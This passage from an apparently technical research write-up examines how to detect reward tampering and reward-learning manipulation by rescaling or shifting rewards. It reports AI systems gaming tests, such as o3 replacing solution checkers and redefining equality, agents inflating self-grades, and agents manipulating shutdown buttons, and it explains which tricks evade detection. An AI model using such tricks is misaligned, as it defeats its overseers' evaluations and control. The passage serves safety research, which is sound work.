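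They illustrate both kinds with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want it to earn 1 point per step for each diamond in a goal area and lose 1 point per step for each rock there.

In the version with reward function tampering, the value of a diamond flips between +1 and −1 when the agent stands on one tile, and the value of a rock does the same on another. At the start, rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1, the reverse of what is intended. A user on a third tile restores the intended values whenever the agent passes. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and gather both diamonds and rocks. A diamond and a rock in the goal area then earn 2 points per step instead of the intended 0.

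In the version with input tampering, the agent cannot change the reward function, which counts the diamonds that a camera shows in the goal area. The camera covers four squares, and visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to its image of one of them. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and going to the goal area. If it also needs the camera to find its way, it has some reason to keep the image accurate. It loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

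### Agents that keep to their present reward function

One design removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 2007 and call it current-reward-function optimisation. Let Θₜ be the settings of the reward function at step t, and suppose the agent is now at step n. An ordinary agent maximises the sum on the left, and a current-reward-function agent maximises the sum on the right:

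$$\sum_{t>n} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>n} R(S_t;\Theta_n)$$

The agent on the right scores every future state with its current reward function. If that function subtracts a point for each rock, the agent gains nothing by changing the value of rocks to +1, because it would still score each rock in the resulting pile at −1.

The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it considers that a new reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it protects its current reward function, even a wrong one. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always pursue its current reward, it neither avoids the user nor changes the reward function, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

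This design does not prevent input tampering, because the present reward function still gives full points for fake diamonds. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, since an agent that taped a photograph to the lens can know that the diamond is not there. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

### An invented example with a reward register

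An agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward only if tampering brings more reward than honest work. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the highest possible reward everywhere. A tester can therefore try to expose tampering by changing the reward for honest work.

Suppose a delivery robot has time either to deliver parcels during its shift, for a return of 10, or to overwrite its reward register, the place in memory that holds the reward signal, for a fixed return of 50. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists this register among the parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with. The robot is a signal-maximiser, meaning that it chooses whichever option gives the higher return as read from the register. It therefore tampers when the delivery reward is at its normal scale.

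Suppose the engineer multiplies the task reward by k before it reaches the register. Deliveries now return 10k, but overwriting still returns 50, because the robot's number replaces whatever the register contained. The robot tampers when k is 4, is indifferent when k is 5 and delivers parcels when k is 6.

If the engineer instead multiplies the number after it leaves the register, the overwritten value grows too, so the robot compares 10k with 50k and tampers at every scale. This mistake is easy to make because training code often reads a score that a separate grading program has already written to a file. A tester who changes the reward multiplier in the training code is then multiplying after the point where the agent could tamper.

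The engineer should also try values of k below 1. A robot that could get only 8 points by overwriting the register would deliver parcels at the normal delivery reward and look harmless. At k = 0.7, deliveries earn only 7 points, so the robot starts to tamper.

A reaction to k does not prove tampering, because the robot with the built-in battery penalty reacts too. To distinguish the two robots, the engineer can instead add a constant b to the reward once per run, whatever the robot does, before the reward reaches the register. The robot with the battery penalty receives b on every route, so it has no reason to change its choice. The tampering robot erases the bonus when it overwrites the register, so it compares 10 + b for working with 50 for tampering, and returns to work when b exceeds 40.

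This second test works only if the bonus is added before the reward reaches the register. Otherwise the robot compares 10 + b with 50 + b and keeps tampering. The test also fails if the robot adds 50 to the register instead of replacing the value there, because the robot then keeps the bonus whether or not it tampers, so the bonus doesn't change its behaviour.

The table compares this robot with agents that have the other three motives. The proxy exploiter can get 10 points by working honestly or 12 by using a flaw in the task reward, for example by scanning parcels and driving off with them. The last row uses the child who can steer towards learning either a reward of 10 for banking or a reward of 1 for medicine.

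| Motive | Multiply by k before the register | Multiply by k after the register | Add b before the register | Add b after the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the intended task | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Exploiting a flaw in the proxy | No change (12k against 10k) | No change (12k against 10k) | No change (12 + b against 10 + b) | No change (12 + b against 10 + b) |
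| Raising the signal by overwriting the register | Stops tampering when k exceeds 5 | No change (50k against 10k) | Stops tampering when b exceeds 40 | No change (50 + b against 10 + b) |
| Steering which reward it learns, when the tester changes all candidate rewards alike | No change (10k against 1k) | No change (10k against 1k) | No change (10 + b against 1 + b) | No change (10 + b against 1 + b) |

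Rescaling can therefore expose some tampering, but it does not detect proxy exploitation. A current-reward-function agent also passes the test, because it uses its current function to score a shift spent tampering, and so gives that shift the same reward as any other shift that leaves the parcels undelivered.

These predictions assume perfect maximisers. A Boltzmann-rational agent may react to k whatever its motive, but the direction of its reaction still helps to distinguish motives. When k is applied before the register, raising it moves the tampering robot towards honest work but makes the proxy exploiter use the flaw more consistently.

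### Getting the change to the agent

The robot in the example reacts at once because it uses its reward to plan. Most AI systems no longer read any reward once training has fixed their weights.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes language models that cheated in tests of their abilities, even though they received no reward for their scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks they learned to cheat because cheating earned reward during training. Multiplying the test scores by ten would not have changed the models' behaviour.

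The tester can retrain the model with the new reward, but this is expensive for a large model and produces a new agent whose behaviour may not reveal the old one's motive. The new agent also has to discover the tampering option. If it never does, it will work honestly at every value of k.

Retrained agents can also be far from the best policy for their reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned reward for relieving artificial needs, and some had a button that reset the needs to zero. Pressing it is input tampering, because it changes the reward function's input. Relieving needs could return at most 0.75 in total, while the best runs that reached the goal returned at least 1.46 on every layout checked. In these runs, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then did the task.

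The trained agents did not find this policy. With the button, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and their choices stayed close to random. A tester might mistake this failure to learn for a preference for the button over the task.

Metoyer then gave the agents a small penalty for each press. With a penalty of 0.01 they learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 they learned it in all 20. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy reached the goal at every penalty, so the returns alone do not explain the sudden improvement. Similarly, retrained agents may stop tampering at a k very different from the one predicted from the returns.

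The test takes less compute if the weights stay fixed and the model sees rewards in its prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave language models a record of their earlier answers with numerical rewards, and the answers improved as the record grew. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could start gaming their tasks after reflecting on earlier attempts in the prompt, without further training.

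However, improvement does not show that a model is using the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, saw similar improvement, but it hardly changed when they reversed the rewards, replaced them with random numbers or left them out. They also gave six models fixed sets of five earlier attempts and varied only the attached rewards. The true rewards helped more than both the random and the reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and task. In 213 combinations, the model did no better than it did without any earlier attempts.

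A model that behaves the same when the rewards in its prompt are made ten times larger may therefore just be making little use of them. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, probably none larger than GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Stronger models may make more use of rewards.

A model may also disbelieve what the prompt says about rewards. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a model from late in the training that led to OpenAI's o3 saw hints about which answers a grader would reward. The model followed hints labelled as reward or score, but not those labelled as cost or loss. When the prompt warned that humans would review its reasoning if it broke the user's instructions, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff. How a model reacts to stated rewards therefore depends on both its motive and whether it believes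 the statement.

Finally, the tester can change what the model believes about its rewards by fine-tuning it on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. This takes a separate training run for each belief. She must also check that the model has adopted the belief and that the fine-tuning has not changed its behaviour in other ways.

### Tampering that rescaling misses

METR gives three examples of o3 tampering with its tests:

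- Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned that, and disabled the synchronisation needed to time its work.
- In another task, it redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output came out as true.
- In a programming contest, it replaced the function that checks solutions with one that always reports success.

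In each of these three tricks, the scoring program computed a score from a false result in the usual way, and nothing overwrote the final score with a fixed number. Multiplying the final score by k would have multiplied the false scores too, so rescaling would have missed all three tricks. The engineer could not have multiplied earlier, because o3 interfered before there was a score to multiply.

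If the engineer multiplies the output of the reward function by k in either version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the reward from tampering also scales by k. A fake diamond then earns k points, the same as a real one. An agent that has set the values of both rocks and diamonds to +1 earns 2k for a diamond and a rock, but only k for the diamond alone.

Even an agent that overwrites the register can defeat the test if it chooses which number to write. When deliveries start to return 60, it can write 500. It could also write the largest number the register can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and then no practical k would make the reward for honest work higher.

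Capping rewards does not help. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always earns 1, and that a step of honest work earns at most r, where r < 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that always tampers gets 1/(1 − γ), the highest return possible. If it works honestly on the first step, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), even if every later step earns the maximum. The difference is at least 1 − r, so tampering is better for any γ. If the engineer multiplies the honest reward but keeps the cap, she can at best make honest work tie with tampering.

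The test can also come too late. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and tests. Later versions inherit these changes, so the effects of tampering can persist and build up. If an earlier version has disconnected the register, multiplying the task reward doesn't change the signal later versions receive. The engineer therefore needs to start from a copy of the system she knows is clean.

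### How often language models tamper

Language models do tamper when they can, though the rates vary greatly with the task. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, another set, where o3 eventually cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests the difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. These figures also include other kinds of cheating, such as looking up the answer.

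Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured tampering separately in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents had to improve machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and sentiment analysis, and could edit the script that measured their success. The agents used either TinyLlama or a Qwen model, with 240 runs per model under each set of security rules. In half of the runs, the agents changed the evaluation without being told to. When the score came from a protected copy of the script, no tampering succeeded.

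This rate should be interpreted with caution because any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whether or not the agent was trying to raise its score. The results also combine two agent set-ups, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one set-up always edited the script and the other never did.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer questions and then grade their own answers. When a model's own grade served as its reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20.

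Control over the reward explained only part of the inflation. Self-assigned grades exceeded the accuracy of the summaries by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, and by 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Models could also tamper while still doing the task. Mistral got 75% of arithmetic questions right while inflating its grades.

Evidence of input tampering is less clear. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in a grid where an agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the reward based on appearances but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards, so the model may have misunderstood the task.

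High rates of cheating are not always evidence of tampering. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found overall cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, but in most of its tasks, cheating meant reading a hidden answer or someone else's work. An agent that submits a stolen answer gets its score from a grader it has not tampered with, so rescaling would not detect this kind of cheating either.

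None of these studies varied the size of the reward while the agent could tamper with it. Metoyer came closest by varying the penalty for pressing the button, but changed the size of the bonus for relieving needs only when there was no button.

Studies of other kinds of cheating have described rewards in words. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models. In one of their eight settings, the model chose between a misaligned action that would get high reward and an aligned one that would not, but they did not vary the size of the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports less effect than expected from telling models to win, promising reward and punishment, or threatening to replace them if they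 lost.

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) did vary the size of a tempting reward in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats seeds, and added a bait worth 1.5 or 6 times as much as a seed. The agents ate similar amounts of bait at both values, but the bait also made the snake grow by 4 squares in one case and 8 in the other, so the effect of the reward is hard to isolate. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees addictive behaviour, but with their settings the bait would meet it only if it were worth more than 55 times as much as a seed. Eating the bait was also not tampering, because the bait was part of the official reward.

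## Detecting manipulation of the reward-learning process

To detect an agent that steers which reward it learns, the tester has to raise one candidate reward and leave the others unchanged. Multiplying all the candidates by the same factor, or raising them all by the same amount, does not expose the steering. Whether an honest agent should ignore a change to only one candidate depends on how it learns its reward.

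### What a learning process is

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history, h. Each candidate reward function Rᵢ gives a single number to a complete history, like the return of a whole run. The learning process, ρ, is a rule that gives the probability that each candidate is the right one, given the history. The agent maximises the reward it expects from whichever candidate the process settles on, so the value of a policy π is

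$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_i P(R_i \mid h, \rho)\, R_i(h)$$

A child is choosing between banking (10 points) and medicine (1 point). The child's only action is to ask one parent, whose answer settles the choice. The points for each career are the same whichever parent the child asks. There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the two parents could give, and the child starts with a probability for each.

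A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment μ, and the learning process must amount to working out which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions then affect how much it finds out, but not which reward function is right.

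Unriggability is a weaker condition, which every uninfluenceable process meets and some influenceable ones also meet. The expected reward function is the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by the probability that the process settles on it. A process is unriggable if this expected reward function is the same for every policy, both at the start and from every later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable.

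The child's process can be of any type, depending on what the child believes about the parents. If the child is certain that the parents will agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. It is unriggable because asking either parent leads to each career half the time. It is influenceable because no η can fit the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother is certain of the banker reward, and this environment is consistent with her answer, so η would have to give the banker reward probability 1 there. By the same reasoning, a child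 who hears "doctor" from the father is certain of the doctor reward, so η would also have to give the doctor reward probability 1 in that environment.

### The shift test

Armstrong and colleagues do not derive a test of behaviour from these definitions, but a short calculation gives one. Let pᵢ(π) be the probability that the process ends on Rᵢ when the agent follows policy π. If the tester adds a constant cᵢ to each candidate Rᵢ, the value of the policy becomes

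$$V'(\pi) = V(\pi) + \sum_i c_i\, p_i(\pi)$$

If no policy can alter the probabilities pᵢ, the added sum is the same for all policies and their ranking does not change. If some policy can alter them, then for some i there is a policy that ends on Rᵢ more or less often than the current best policy. A large enough positive cᵢ puts it ahead if it ends on Rᵢ more often, and a large enough negative cᵢ puts it ahead if it ends on Rᵢ less often. The agent's choices therefore stay the same under all offsets exactly when no policy can alter the probabilities.

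The table shows what happens when the tester adds 20 to the doctor reward.

| What the child believes | Type of process | Value of asking mother / father | After adding 20 to the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | 5.5 / 5.5 | 15.5 / 15.5 |
| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.5 / 5.5 | 15.5 / 15.5 |
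| The mother says "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | 10 / 1 | 10 / 21 |

When the parents disagree, the child switches from the mother to the father once the offset exceeds 9. When they agree, the child has no reason to prefer either parent, whatever the offset.

The tester should add a constant to a single candidate reward function rather than multiply it. If an agent has to act while it still thinks banking and medicine are equally likely to be right, multiplying the doctor reward by 20 gives it a good reason to pick up a stethoscope instead of money, even if it cannot influence which reward function is learned. Whether the agent receives an added constant depends only on which reward function the process settles on, not on how well the agent performs under it.

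The test can miss manipulation if the offset is too small. If an agent can raise the probability of the doctor reward by only one percentage point, and loses 0.1 points overall by doing so, it will not manipulate the process until the offset exceeds 10. The tester should therefore try both positive and negative offsets much larger than the rewards themselves.

Randomness in the agent's choices does not cause false alarms here, as it does when the tester rescales rewards. If the agent cannot alter the probabilities of the candidate reward functions, the offsets add the same amount to the expected value of every action, so even a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action as often as before. A risk-averse agent may react, because a large offset on one candidate makes asking a question a gamble, which the agent may prefer to avoid.

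With three or more candidates, the test can be stricter than the definition of unriggability. Suppose the third candidate is the average of the first two, and the agent can choose between the third for certain and an even chance of each of the other two. Both options give the same expected reward function, so the process is unriggable. But if the tester adds 20 to the third candidate alone, the agent will choose it. The tester can avoid this by making the third offset the average of the other two.

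If the agent reacts to the reward change, the learning process is riggable and the agent is exploiting it, as any competent maximiser would. The remedy is usually to change the process. Armstrong and colleagues expect nearly every process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable. For example, a supervisor may reasonably switch a delivery robot from letters to furniture after watching it crumple letters. The robot's actions then affect its reward function even though it has manipulated nobody, and a large offset would give it a reason to crumple more letters.

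### Giving up reward under every candidate

A riggable learning process can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the parents disagree and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor reward and a value of 1. Yet asking the father scores higher under both reward functions, because it avoids the lost point.

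Armstrong and colleagues define a policy as sacrificing reward with certainty if, from some point on, another policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable reward-learning process never does this. In such a process, the expected reward function is the same for all policies, so a policy that is guaranteed to do better under every candidate also has a higher value.

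Their Theorem 7 shows that a learning process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of the candidate reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function in a way that preserves mixtures, so the average of two candidates becomes the average of their replacements.

One direction follows from the result on unriggable processes, because relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable. For the other, suppose the process is riggable:

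1. Find the latest point at which two policies still lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Since nothing after the next action can make such a difference, the two policies must take different actions there, *a* and *b*.
2. Relabel the candidates so that each one pays exactly 1 point less after *a* than after *b*, and nothing if the agent does neither.
3. Choose the relabelling so that R₁ pays 1 after *a* and 2 after *b*, while R₂ pays −1 after *a* and 0 after *b*.

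Action *a* leads to R₁, so it is worth 1. Action *b* leads to R₂, so it is worth 0. The agent takes *a*, although every candidate reward function gives *b* 1 point more. In the example of disagreeing parents, *a* is asking the mother and *b* is asking the father.

These relabellings are much broader than the shifts in the test, which add a constant to each candidate reward function and so preserve its ranking of histories. A relabelling can replace the candidate with a completely different function. Shifts alone may never produce a sacrifice. In the original example, each reward function gives the same reward whichever parent the child asks, and this remains true after any shift, so asking one parent can't be worse than asking the other under both functions. The shift test still works because it checks whether the agent's choice changes, and the new choice does not have to be a sacrifice.

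### Asking for directions in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tried the parents' example on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The agent receives 10 for reaching the money under the banker reward and 1 for reaching the stethoscope under the doctor reward, and it loses 0.1 for every move under both. An agent that has asked neither parent assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

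They treated the mother's opinion as correct. For comparison, they also trained an agent whose reward function is what the mother would say if asked, so it does not have to ask when it already knows her answer. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action by trial and error. The table gives the returns of their best policies.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Return by its own reckoning | Correct return | Comparison agent |
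|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

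When the parents disagree, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to ask her even though it already knows her answer, because the banker reward counts in full only after she has answered. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

When both parents favour medicine, the agent avoids asking because the money is worth half of 10 while it stays ignorant and nothing once it has an answer. The shift test exposes this behaviour by adding c to the doctor reward, which raises the value of taking the money without asking to 4.9 + c/2 and the value of asking the father and fetching the stethoscope to 0.7 + c. Once c exceeds 8.4, the agent starts asking.

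The agent with independent parents passes the test even though it earns less than half the reward it estimates. It asks the father because he is closer, and it fetches the wrong thing when the parents disagree.

### Manipulation that the shift test misses

A chess example from the same paper shows a more deliberate kind of manipulation. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

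The learning process is nevertheless unriggable, because the agent has an even chance of ending up with each reward function whether or not it swaps. If the tester adds c to the reward for a white win, the expected reward rises by c/2 both with and without the swap, so the agent goes on swapping. The agent therefore passes the shift test for every offset, even though it has reversed its goal.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, found a similar gap with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths. The agent can make three of one or one of the other, and it finds out which is easier before it acts. If it learns nothing about its values, it makes three of the easier thing, which is worth an expected 1.5 because each value has a probability of one half. If it asks, it will be told that the harder thing is right and will make one of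 it, which is worth 1. It therefore avoids asking, although the probability of each value would remain one half either way.

His solution is to require that, given any fact about the world, the agent's actions leave the expected probability of each value unchanged. In the chess example, when the coin lands heads, the reward for a white win has probability 1 if the agent leaves the rewards alone and 0 if it swaps them, so the process fails this condition. He did not know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

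His condition suggests a better test. The tester can add c to the reward for a white win only when the coin lands heads. An agent that leaves the rewards alone gains c/2 on average, and one that swaps them gains nothing. If the agent would win half its games honestly and can always lose on purpose, honest play is worth 0.5 + c/2 and swapping is worth 1, so the agent stops swapping once c exceeds 1. If the learning process were uninfluenceable and the agent could not affect the coin, it would have no reason to react to the added reward. However, the tester has to guess which facts matter.

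A process that passes the test now may also fail it later. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. But *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that only the uninfluenceable process is stable when the agent gains extra information. Suppose the child with independent parents overhears that the mother favours banking. Asking her is now worth 10, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable without any change to its rules.

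### Why the tester needs access to the learning process

Someone who sees only the agent's total reward cannot run the shift test. The learning process and the candidate reward functions combine into a single reward function, which gives each history the average of the candidates' rewards, weighted by the probabilities the process assigns them. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from this combined function whether the process is riggable. For example, the child with disagreeing parents behaves exactly like a child with nothing to learn, whose fixed reward function gives a reward of 10 for talking to the mother and 1 for talking to the father.

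The tester therefore needs to know the candidates and be able to add an offset to one of them before the process combines them. With this access, she may be able to calculate the probabilities pᵢ for different policies directly and find out whether the process is riggable without running the agent. The shift test then adds evidence about whether the agent has noticed that it can rig the process and does so.

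A small change outside the rule for updating rewards can make a process riggable, so reading the rule alone is not enough. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the secret parts of a forum. The bot is rewarded for admitting users who have a right to enter, and checks this right by asking for a password. The process is sound as long as the bot only checks. If it can also talk freely to users, it can earn more reward by telling them the password while nominally asking for it.

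### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to an agent. "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable. "Maximise the reward that will be written in it in an hour" is highly riggable, because the agent can write in the envelope itself. "Maximise the reward that would have been written in it if we had not turned you on" is also uninfluenceable. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

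The general method starts with a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing or always asking the mother. For each environment, the designer works out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward functions the original process would learn from them:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The agent's own policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so it cannot influence the result. The comparison agent in the gridworld works this way, and its default policy is to walk east to the mother.

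*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Human staff check the age of one guest in a hundred and penalise the robot for mistakes. The robot earns about 0.50 points per guest if it judges age by appearance, but 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore replace the condition that a guest has a wristband with the condition that the guest would have one if the robot always checked identity cards. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

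The main objection is that this method removes people's control over the agent in the actual world. If a staff member removes a wristband for some new reason, the robot's reward does not change, because the removal would not have happened under the default policy. The designer also has to choose a good default policy and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also offer a version that uses real checks. The robot earns reward only for drinks served to guests whom the staff check. Since it cannot predict which guests those will be, it has to treat every guest properly. This needs a random check that the robot can neither predict nor influence.

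### Cancelling the incentive with offsets

A suitable offset can also remove the incentive it tests for. A guest with a wristband is worth 1 point to the concert robot, because the robot can sell them a drink, and a guest without one is worth 0. If the designer adds 1 point for every guest without a wristband, all guests are worth the same and the robot goes back to judging by appearance. With an offset of 2, the robot would try to make sure that nobody had a wristband.

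Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed such offsets to control an AI that might take over the explosives meant to destroy it. He picks a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives with high probability. In the worlds where the event happens, he subtracts the utility the AI would expect there and adds what it would expect if the event did not happen. Until the event, the AI's decisions do not depend on how likely the event is, so it has no reason to interfere. The designer does not need to understand the rest of the AI's utility function.

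The offset has to be exactly right. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows this for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent follows its normal utility function until someone presses the button, and then follows one that rewards shutting down. Adding a constant to the shutdown function does not change what the agent does after the press. But the paper proves that if the constant is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent the press, and if it is too high, the agent will use resources to cause it, perhaps by alarming its programmers. The shift test relies on the same effect.

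Because the agent's prospects change as it acts, they recalculate the offset for each first action *a*:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a\right]$$

Here U_N is the normal utility and U_S is the shutdown utility. The expected total is now the same whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

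The agent also has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues prove that it would give up its ability to shut down for any gain in normal utility, however small. For example, if it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not spend any time making the machines obey the button.

A second objection is that the agent can "manage the news" by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The offset gives the agent the same amount after a press, so the agent values building the arm twice as highly as watching. In a simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility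 Preservation* (2019), an agent with this kind of correction gambled even when the odds were against it.

The shift test would miss this manipulation. If the tester adds a constant to the shutdown utility, the recalculated offset cancels it. If she adds it to the normal utility, the offset adds it to the shutdown utility too. Either way, the agent's choices stay the same, and it still builds the arm.

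Offsets can also help an agent move from one set of values to another without resisting or seeking the change. However, Armstrong acknowledges that before the change, the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later to make a tiny gain now. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that such a correction is unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting it.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a later variant called causal indifference, which evaluates the agent's plans as if someone outside its influence had set the instruction. The agent does not try to influence the instruction, but it prepares to follow it and avoids building helpers that would ignore it. It still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so it may carry out an instruction based on a mistake.

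## How training algorithms respond to rescaled and shifted rewards

The equivalence results apply to exactly optimal agents, but a real training run starts from arbitrary estimates and takes a limited number of steps. Shifting or rescaling the reward can change what the agent learns during training, so an engineer who retrains the delivery robot on an equivalent reward may get a robot that takes a different route even though its incentives are the same. Such differences are the main source of false alarms in tests that retrain the agent.

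### A shift changes what the agent tries

Many algorithms choose actions by their estimated Q-values, which usually start near zero. Suppose an agent in a task that never ends can pull one of two levers at every step. The left lever gives a reward of 1, the right lever gives 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent happens to try the left lever first, so its estimate for that lever rises above zero while its estimate for the right lever stays at zero. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will pull the left lever forever.

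The engineer then subtracts 3 points from every reward, so the left-hand lever gives a reward of −2 and the right-hand lever gives −1. The right-hand lever is still better by 1 point. But the agent's first pull on the left-hand lever now lowers its estimate for that lever below the starting value of zero, so the untried right-hand lever looks better and the agent tries it. Each pull lowers the estimate for that lever towards its true value, and the agent keeps comparing the two estimates until it settles on the right-hand lever.

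The shift lowers every true value by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Starting the estimates at zero therefore has the same effect as starting them at 30 under the original rewards, where the true values are only 19 and 20. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended this equivalence to neural networks. A negative shift makes an agent explore, which helped in the paper's experiments when agents had to search for a goal. A positive shift makes an agent keep to what it has already tried, which helped agents there that learned from a fixed set of recordings, where untried actions are risky.

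Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, found that adding a constant to the reward at every step can substantially change an agent's performance. Their agent controlled a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of bits. It earned reward for progress and lost 1 point for each candidate string the algorithm evaluated. Without a shift, the best agents needed about 2,500 evaluations on average for strings of 300 bits. They needed 2,564 when 5 was added to the reward at each step, but only 1,835 when 5 was subtracted, close to the 1,725 of a near-optimal policy.

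Exploration may explain only part of that improvement. An episode (one run of the task) ends when the algorithm finds the string, so the shift of −5 also gave the agent a reason to finish in fewer steps. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that the shifted agents changed their policies more during training and were less certain of their choices, as one would expect from extra exploration.

The response to reward changes also depends on the algorithm. In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a Q-learning agent with an automatically chosen reward shift did about as well as policies derived from theory. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly, failed to find good policies on the same problem, even after an automated search over its settings.

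### Large offsets hide small differences

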